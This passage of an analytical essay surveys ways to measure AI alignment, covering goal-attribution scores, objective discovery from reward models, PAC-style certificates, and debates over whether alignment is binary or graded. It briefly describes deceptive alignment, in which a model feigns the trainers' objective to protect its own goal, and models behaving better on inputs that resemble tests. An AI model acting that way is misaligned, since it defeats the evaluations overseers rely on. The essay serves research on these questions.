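In their example, cheese lies to a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this move a probability of 80%. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

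To see how the measure handles a proxy, consider a mouse that always goes left. The following scores come from the same formula.

| How often the cheese is on the left | Score for "reach the cheese" | Score for "go left" |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The second row separates the goals clearly, while the first barely does. The rise in the last row is an artefact, because MEG scores a policy as highly for reliably avoiding a goal as for reliably reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues mention this property and suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random. The last figure would then be −0.37. Anyone who used MEG to estimate alignment would need that correction.

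MEG also has difficulty with suboptimality alignment. Suppose the cleaning robot wants only dust but doesn't know that its hose can lift soil. It always cleans the floor, which yields 1 unit of dust. Emptying the plant pot would yield 10, and standing idle would yield none. The formula uses the real consequences of each option rather than the robot's beliefs about them, so the robot scores only 0.23 out of a possible 1.10 for the goal of collecting dust, or −0.23 with the correction. It scores the full 1.10 for the goal of a clean floor, so MEG attributes the wrong goal to it.

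The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each, so scores from different environments are not directly comparable. Researchers with no particular goal in mind can search a family of goals for the best fit, but adding goals to the family can raise the best score and never lower it.

### Recovering several objectives at once

Goal attribution depends on someone proposing the right candidate goals. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that generates candidates in plain English. It needs the prompts, the reward that training gave to each answer, and a series of *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training), so it cannot be used with the finished model alone. It outputs a short list of objectives with a weight for each.

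Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time. It selects the prompts on which the objectives found so far explain the reward worst. A language model reads the answers that successive checkpoints gave to those prompts and describes how they changed. The method takes the description that reduces the remaining error the most and applies two checks. Other language models, working from the description alone, must give the answers similar scores, and the average score must follow a simple trend over training.

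Chen and colleagues first tested Obj-Disco on rewards that they had built from three known objectives. A new model trained on the recovered objectives received more than 90% of the true reward that the original model received. The same was true for several publicly available reward models whose objectives nobody had specified. In a user study, participants saw an answer from the original model and picked the most similar answer from four other models. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best alternative method and 20.6% for the untrained base model.

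A case study applied Obj-Disco to a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, it found a weight of 0.35 on specific and clear advice, 0.27 on longer answers and 0.08 on being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. Over 34 runs, it found a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time, so a single run misses the problem about four times in ten. A simpler method that asked a language model for all the objectives at once never found one, and a list of 15 objectives prepared by hand revealed one in 44.1% of runs. Obj-Disco also requires a lot of computation, and it relies on language models both to score answers and to decide which objectives count as misaligned.

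Chen and colleagues describe the results as implicit objectives that the model has learned. But the method fits its list of objectives to the reward, so it is better suited to finding flaws in the base objective than to finding a learned objective that differs from it. In mazes where every door is red, "reach doors" and "reach red things" reproduce the reward equally well, so a fit above 90% could not show which the agent pursues. Even an objective with a weight of only 0.08 can decide behaviour when the model has an option that scores very highly on it.

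### A guarantee about behaviour

Limiting how often a model misbehaves does not require identifying its objective. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a framework for this, Aligned-PAC learning. It extends "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new ones.

One approach represents the designers' intention as a large collection of requirements. Each has a loss that scores behaviour, a distribution of situations and a maximum acceptable average loss. Each requirement is called a "proxy", but it is a test that people specify, not a goal that the model pursues. One measure of a model is the probability that it violates a requirement drawn at random from the collection.

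Separate thresholds for each region stop success in one from compensating for failure in another. Suppose one self-driving model imitates people slightly better on wide roads, while another responds far better to rare hazards. The average loss may favour the first model because hazards are rare. With separate thresholds, the first model fails the one for hazards, however well it does on wide roads.

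Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the *mis-alignment gap* as the average penalty over all requirements in the collection minus the average over those used in training. The penalty for a requirement is the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold. A small gap is reassuring only if the training penalty is also small, since a model that fails every requirement by the same amount has no gap.

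They also offer a simpler certificate. Testers draw n requirements at random, test each on k fresh examples and accept the model only if it passes all of them:

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil$$

A model that violates more than a share ε of requirements by a margin above γ then passes with probability at most δ. Setting ε and δ to 0.05 and γ to 0.1 gives 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 tests. Estimating the mis-alignment gap to within 0.05 with the same confidence takes about 14,000 fresh requirements and 561,000 examples using the simpler of two methods. The second method scales better, and provably no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

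Suppose each of the twenty regions from the first example has a requirement that at most 10% of results be bad. Model Q violates one of the twenty, and the chance that 120 random draws all miss it is about 0.2%. The certificate limits only the risk of accepting a bad model. It would almost certainly reject Model P too, even though P satisfies every requirement. P's true rate of bad results is 5%, so it has about a 90% chance of staying within the threshold on 35 examples, but less than a one in 100,000 chance of doing so 120 times in a row. With 400 examples per requirement, P would nearly always pass.

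Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training procedure that repeatedly gives more weight to requirements the model still violates. They prove that, with high probability, the result satisfies every training requirement. The proof assumes that a single model could satisfy almost every requirement by a margin, and that ordinary training finds a nearly optimal model for any weighting. The result is a random choice among several trained models, and the guarantee covers their average, not each one. They leave open when success on the training requirements extends to unseen ones.

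The certificate depends on several assumptions. Testers must stop changing the model before they draw the requirements, and if they use the results to improve it, they must test again with new draws. The test examples must also be representative of deployment, which fails if the model behaves better on inputs that look like tests. Above all, the collection of requirements must capture what the designers want. A requirement that nobody has written can't be tested, and if an AI system writes the requirements, it may share blind spots with the model under test. Even if the certificate is correct, the model may badly violate up to 5% of the requirements, and an adversary can look for the situations where it does.

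## Yes or no, ordered classes, or a scale

Alignment could be a property that a model either has or lacks, and a pass-or-fail certificate suits this view. It could come in ordered classes, like exam grades. It could be an amount on a single scale, which a misbehaviour rate can express as one number. Or it could be a profile of several amounts that no single number can replace, and a table of misbehaviour rates by region suits this view.

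### What each answer assumes

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race show who came before whom, but not by how much, and any relabelling that keeps the order keeps all the information. On an *interval* scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Averages need at least an interval scale, because a step up in one value cancels an equal step down in another.

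| Answer | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | A cut-off, which fixes the situations that count and the regret that is too much |
| Ordered classes | Every model belongs to one class, and any two classes have a definite order |
| One scale | Equal steps have equal importance, both along the scale and between situations |
| Profile | Each amount means something by itself, though some models may then have no ranking |

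Within one environment, regret is a ratio scale, which is stronger than an interval scale. Zero regret means that no policy does better, so a regret of 0.4 is twice a regret of 0.2. This doesn't settle how to compare regret across environments, since a regret of 0.3 in a maze matches a regret of 0.3 in a hospital only because of the units chosen for the two reward functions.

Studies of whether language models act on the values they profess show how easily labels turn into amounts. These studies compare a model's words with its actions rather than a learned objective with a base objective, but they face the same measurement problem. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) codes a model's stance on each of ten values as −1, 0 or +1, separately for its statements and its actions. One of the paper's measures adds up the differences and divides by 20, the largest possible total. A model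 that supports one value in words but opposes it in action scores 2/20, or 0.1, and so does a model that professes two values but acts neutrally on both. The formula therefore treats one full reversal and two half-steps as equally bad. It also gives a value that never comes up the same 0 as a neutral stance.

Their other measure scores how well the two sets of labels match on each label separately, then averages the three scores. It treats the labels as unordered categories, so 0 counts as no closer to +1 than −1 does. The first measure, by contrast, assumes more than an order.

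*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports a rate, a distance and a ranking. The rate reduces each answer to one of two options. This loses information, so the researchers added the distance. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses a single scale. It defines the degree of alignment between a set of rules and a set of human values as the expected change in value satisfaction as an agent that follows the rules moves from state to state. Combining several values into one number requires deciding how much of one value makes up for a loss of another.

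### The case for yes or no

Hubinger and colleagues define robust alignment as yes or no, but they often write as if alignment comes in degrees. In approximate alignment, they write, the two objectives are "approximately the same function up to some degree of approximation error". A network that can't represent the base objective may still be "as aligned as possible", and a model that is already competent at proxies may "start becoming more robustly aligned".

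These phrases refer to different quantities: how close two functions are, the best that a given design allows, and a change during training. Even "more robustly aligned" could mean either that a model comes to agree with the base objective in more situations or that it comes to agree more closely in the same ones.

The paper also contains a good argument for the binary view, though it doesn't present it as one. It suggests that partial alignment is a passing stage. A model may for a time pursue both its own objective and the base objective, but Hubinger and colleagues expect this state to be unstable when training is long and varied, because any effort toward the model's own objective lowers its score. As the model becomes more competent, it should either become robustly aligned or become purely deceptive, serving the base objective only to protect its own goal. Once it is purely deceptive,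 its own goal barely affects its outputs in training, so training does little to change that goal.

That prediction applies only to models capable enough to work out what training rewards. A network too small to represent the base objective could stay partly aligned indefinitely, and so could a mouse whose training mazes rarely separate the cheese from the corner.

A binary label also needs a tolerance. If robust alignment requires perfect agreement in every possible situation, probably no trained network has it, and the label doesn't distinguish a good model from a terrible one.

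Developers need a yes or no when they decide whether to release a model. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, instead of whether it is aligned. On that view, the cut-off depends on the decision being made, so a developer may reasonably use a stricter one for a hospital than for a video game.

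### Three agents without a single ranking

Suppose three imaginary agents have the following regrets in three situations.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Situation 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Situation 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Average, weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Worst case | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
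| Situations with regret of at most 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Agents A and B each do at least as well as C in every situation and better in two. Neither A nor B ranks above the other, because A does better in the first two situations and B does better in the third. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked.

Any ranking of A against B depends on something besides their regrets. B does better on the equal-weight average and in the worst case, while A handles more situations well and has the better average if the first situation is common enough. If the first two situations are equally common, A has the lower average regret whenever the third makes up less than about 29% of use. A developer who knows how people will use the agent can therefore choose between A and B without claiming that either is more aligned in general.

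The equal-weight average also depends on the sizes of the regrets, not just their order. If each regret is replaced by its square root, the agents keep the same ranking in every situation, but A's average becomes 0.42 and B's becomes 0.55, so A now ranks ahead of B. Anyone who trusts only the order of the regrets has no reason to prefer either calculation. A and B still rank ahead of C under any transformation that preserves that order.

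A yes-or-no test still requires the choice, because only B passes with a limit of 0.3 in every situation, and only A passes with a limit of 0.1 in the first two.

The profile answer keeps all nine regrets. This is close to the approach of *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), which treats alignment as a property of the whole distribution of outcomes as environments, statements of value and rules of governance vary. But long profiles rarely rank one agent above another. If two agents' regrets were independent and random, one agent would do better in every situation 25% of the time with three situations, but only about 0.2% of the time with ten. Real models' regrets are less random, since a more capable model often does better in all situations. Still, adding a situation can never settle a disagreement like the one between A and B.

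### Classes with and without an order

The terms proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment classify misalignment by its source, not its severity. Misalignment from each source can cause a little harm or a lot, so approximate alignment is not necessarily the mildest.

| Kind | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | An agent seeks red things where almost everything red is a door | A mouse runs to the corner when the cheese is nearly always elsewhere |
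| Approximate | A cleaning robot ignores a strip of floor that gathers little dust | The same robot works where draughts blow most of the dust into that strip |
| Suboptimality | A robot discovers a shortcut that leaves the edges of the floor dirty | A model works out that deceiving its trainers would serve its goal |

The severity of approximate alignment is limited if "nearly the same function" means that the largest error is small, because this limits the regret of each choice. If only the average error in training is small, there is no useful limit. A ranking of the kinds would also have no single place for a mixed case, such as the robot with the potted plants.

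Other lists try to rank types of alignment directly. An informal one, from online discussion of AI risk, starts with *fragile* alignment, in which a system usually follows the gist of its developers' wishes but often fails in unfamiliar conditions. A system with *friendly* alignment cares about people to an important extent, and one with *human-level* alignment cares about them roughly as people care about one another. A system with *strict* alignment follows some set of instructions to the letter. One with *strawberry* alignment could make two strawberries identical down to their cells without disrupting anything else. A system with *robust* alignment reliably produces outcomes that people value, even far from its training conditions.

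One reader objected that these classes aren't all the same kind of thing. "Fragile" names an engineering approach after its weakness, "strict" looks like a mathematical mechanism, and most of the others describe a system from the outside. The reader added that several fragile methods together might produce a robustly aligned system, in which case methods from the lowest class could be used to build a system in the highest.

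The objection is a strong argument against reading the list as a ranking. A strict system may carry out terrible instructions perfectly, and a friendly one may disobey good instructions out of concern for someone, so neither class ranks above the other. The list is not presented as complete, and it openly combines properties that a system can have separately. It works better as a set of questions to ask about a system.

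In a shorter proposal from a similar discussion, alignment isn't binary. A system has "good" alignment if it helps a person work faster and better and does nothing more dangerous than the person would have done alone. It has "even better" alignment if it tries to satisfy the person's considered preferences. A commenter replied that only the second counts as alignment, because alignment should be about values. On this view, the first system has a different safety property, which might give people time to build an aligned system later. Another possibility raised in the exchange is that a system is aligned only up to a certain level of power, so its grade would depend on the strength of optimization.

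Classes do have an order when every system in one class also belongs to the next. Another commenter suggested a spectrum from "perfectly aligned" through "won't kill anyone" to "won't cause human extinction". A system that won't kill anyone also won't cause human extinction, so the order of the last two isn't open to dispute. But the order doesn't show how far apart the classes are, or how much harder one is to achieve than another.

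### Whether partial alignment gives partial safety

Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment can come in degrees, but they deny that a "mostly aligned" superintelligence would produce a mostly good outcome. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a carefully designed system could tolerate some error if its designers knew what they were doing. They also argue that a system might behave well 95% of the time today, for many different reasons, and still leave humanity with no good future.

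This argument requires a measurement that provides only an order and a threshold somewhere along it. The claim that small errors do little harm requires more, because it depends on a definition of a small error.

Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts that nearly correct values would lead to disaster. The traditional argument holds that if a description of human values is slightly wrong, almost every future that fits it is worthless. The argument's examples usually omit something entirely, such as boredom or consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A machine learning system trained on examples makes a different kind of mistake, and its imperfect version of a face usually still looks very much like a face.

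A small invented model shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose people care about two things, resources go to them in shares a and b that add up to 1, and the value of the result is √(ab). The best split is half and half, with a value of 0.5. An AI system that instead maximizes

$$a^{w}\,b^{\,1-w}$$

gives a share w to the first thing. With w = 0.6, the value is 0.49, a loss of only 2%. With w = 0.9, the loss is 40%. With w = 1, the second thing has dropped out of the system's objective and the whole value is lost.

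This favors Grace's view of small errors in weighting and the traditional view of omissions. But it depends on using a function in which neither thing can replace the other and each extra unit adds less than the one before. Where the trade-off is constant, as it was for the cleaning robot and its plant pot, a slight change in weight can flip the outcome.

The size of an error also depends on the measure. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a page of an online research wiki, gives the example of adding a minus sign to a description of human values. This change takes about one bit to describe and produces the worst possible result under strong optimization, although small changes usually have small effects. On the normalized reward distance, however, an objective and its negative are as far apart as two objectives can be. People who disagree about whether values are fragile may therefore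 be disagreeing about which distance to use.

Another objection, from a commenter on Grace's post, was that any maximizer would find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality. Image networks provide some evidence for this. When researchers search without further constraints for the image that most activates part of a network, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. A network can therefore recognize ordinary faces well even if the image it rates as most facelike is very strange. A second commenter thought that Grace's argument mostly holds for proxy alignment but fails for deceptive alignment, because training no longer keeps a deceptive model's goal close to the base objective, so the goal could be completely wrong instead of slightly off.

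Grace also argues that if AI systems gain influence gradually and people can still change them, the outcome depends on how fast people correct errors compared with how fast AI influence grows. She points out that the world already contains imperfectly aligned agents, such as corporations and most individuals, along with laws and social pressures that restrain them.

In an invented example, harm equals the size of the error times the share of decisions AI systems make. If people halve the error every two years while that share doubles every year, the harm grows by about 41% a year. If they halve the error every year while the share doubles every two years, the harm shrinks by about 29% a year. Grace calls the real rates an empirical question that has had little analysis.

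Yudkowsky and Soares reject this picture even if progress is slow. They argue that a system weak enough to study safely will always differ in many critical ways from the first system that people can't stop, so corrections made to the weak system may not carry over. They dispute the illustration's assumptions that people can keep correcting errors and that harm is proportional to error. The main disagreement is whether correction will remain possible as systems become more powerful, and measuring a present-day model's alignment can't settle that.

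### Whether anyone could measure the degree

LaCroix agrees that alignment is a matter of degree, but argues that for sufficiently complex objectives nobody can measure it, even in principle. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, makes the weaker claim that value alignment lacks good metrics and that people mostly understand it intuitively. That leaves open the possibility of finding a good metric later.

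LaCroix describes misalignment along three axes. The *objectives* axis concerns how well a system's formal objective captures what people want. The *information* axis concerns how well people can observe and check the system. The *principals* axis concerns whose interests count. Improvement on one axis doesn't guarantee improvement on another, so a system's alignment is a profile across all three. A system can be well aligned for the company that sells it but badly aligned for the people it affects.

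The impossibility argument concerns the objectives axis. To measure how far a formal objective falls short of the true one, someone must first write the true one down. Designers use formal objectives as stand-ins because they can rarely do that. If they had a reliable measure of the gap, they could use it to build a better stand-in, so the attempt to measure it is circular. LaCroix allows that measurement may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks, and gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of a narrow system whose objective is easy to formalize.

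The premise that people can *rarely* formalize an objective doesn't show that measurement is impossible in principle. People can also judge particular cases without a general formula, as examiners do when they rank essays. LaCroix could answer that such judgments are only another stand-in, and that choosing the judges is itself a choice of values. That is a good reason to doubt an exact figure, but some comparisons still hold. Suppose one of three formulas is the true objective, but nobody knows which. If the three rows of regrets in the earlier table are for these formulas instead of three situations, neither A nor B does worse than C, whichever formula is correct.

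For inner alignment, the base objective is already written down. LaCroix's example of predictive policing shows the difference. Police forces want to reduce crime, but developers train the system to predict recorded arrests, which reflect where officers patrol as well as where crime happens. The gap between predicting arrests and reducing crime is a problem of outer alignment, and LaCroix's argument applies to it. Anyone with a new city's arrest records can separately measure how badly the trained system predicts arrests there. A perfect result would mean the system serves its base objective, which might still be a poor one.

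The same holds when the base objective is a reward model with billions of parameters. Nobody can summarize such an objective in a sentence, but a program can compute its score for any answer, so there is no circularity. The score may still poorly reflect what people want.

LaCroix instead links inner alignment to the information axis, arguing that very complex systems may become too opaque for any feasible method to verify. This is a separate argument about access to the system. The framework also has no clear place for a learned objective, because LaCroix holds that an artificial agent's only values are the objective function people program into it. For example, it does not clearly account for a mouse that heads for the corner after training on cheese, since nobody programmed that goal.

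Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, holds that alignment with a specified target is testable in principle if the target is fixed in advance. Otherwise, later events can change the verdict. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2000, people would reasonably have called that aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, people judging by consequences alone could call the same act misaligned. AI systems may also change the values by which people judge them. A written base objective avoids both problems because it stays the same until someone rewrites it.

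Großmann expects verification to be difficult. He cites proofs that deciding whether a system has an alignment property on every possible input is computationally intractable for simple networks in the worst case, and impossible for systems that can run any program. A finite number of tests also can't certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited. He acknowledges that these results don't rule out particular systems and properties that are easy to check.

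A degree of alignment can be easier to establish than a yes-or-no answer about all inputs. If regret runs from 0 to 1 and testers can draw situations at random from those the model will meet, 738 draws are enough to estimate its average regret to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many possible situations there are. The testers need to know the best achievable return in each situation they draw, and the estimate holds only while the model keeps meeting the same mix of situations. The estimate also doesn't limit the worst case, because a situation that makes up one in a million of the total will almost certainly be missing from the sample.
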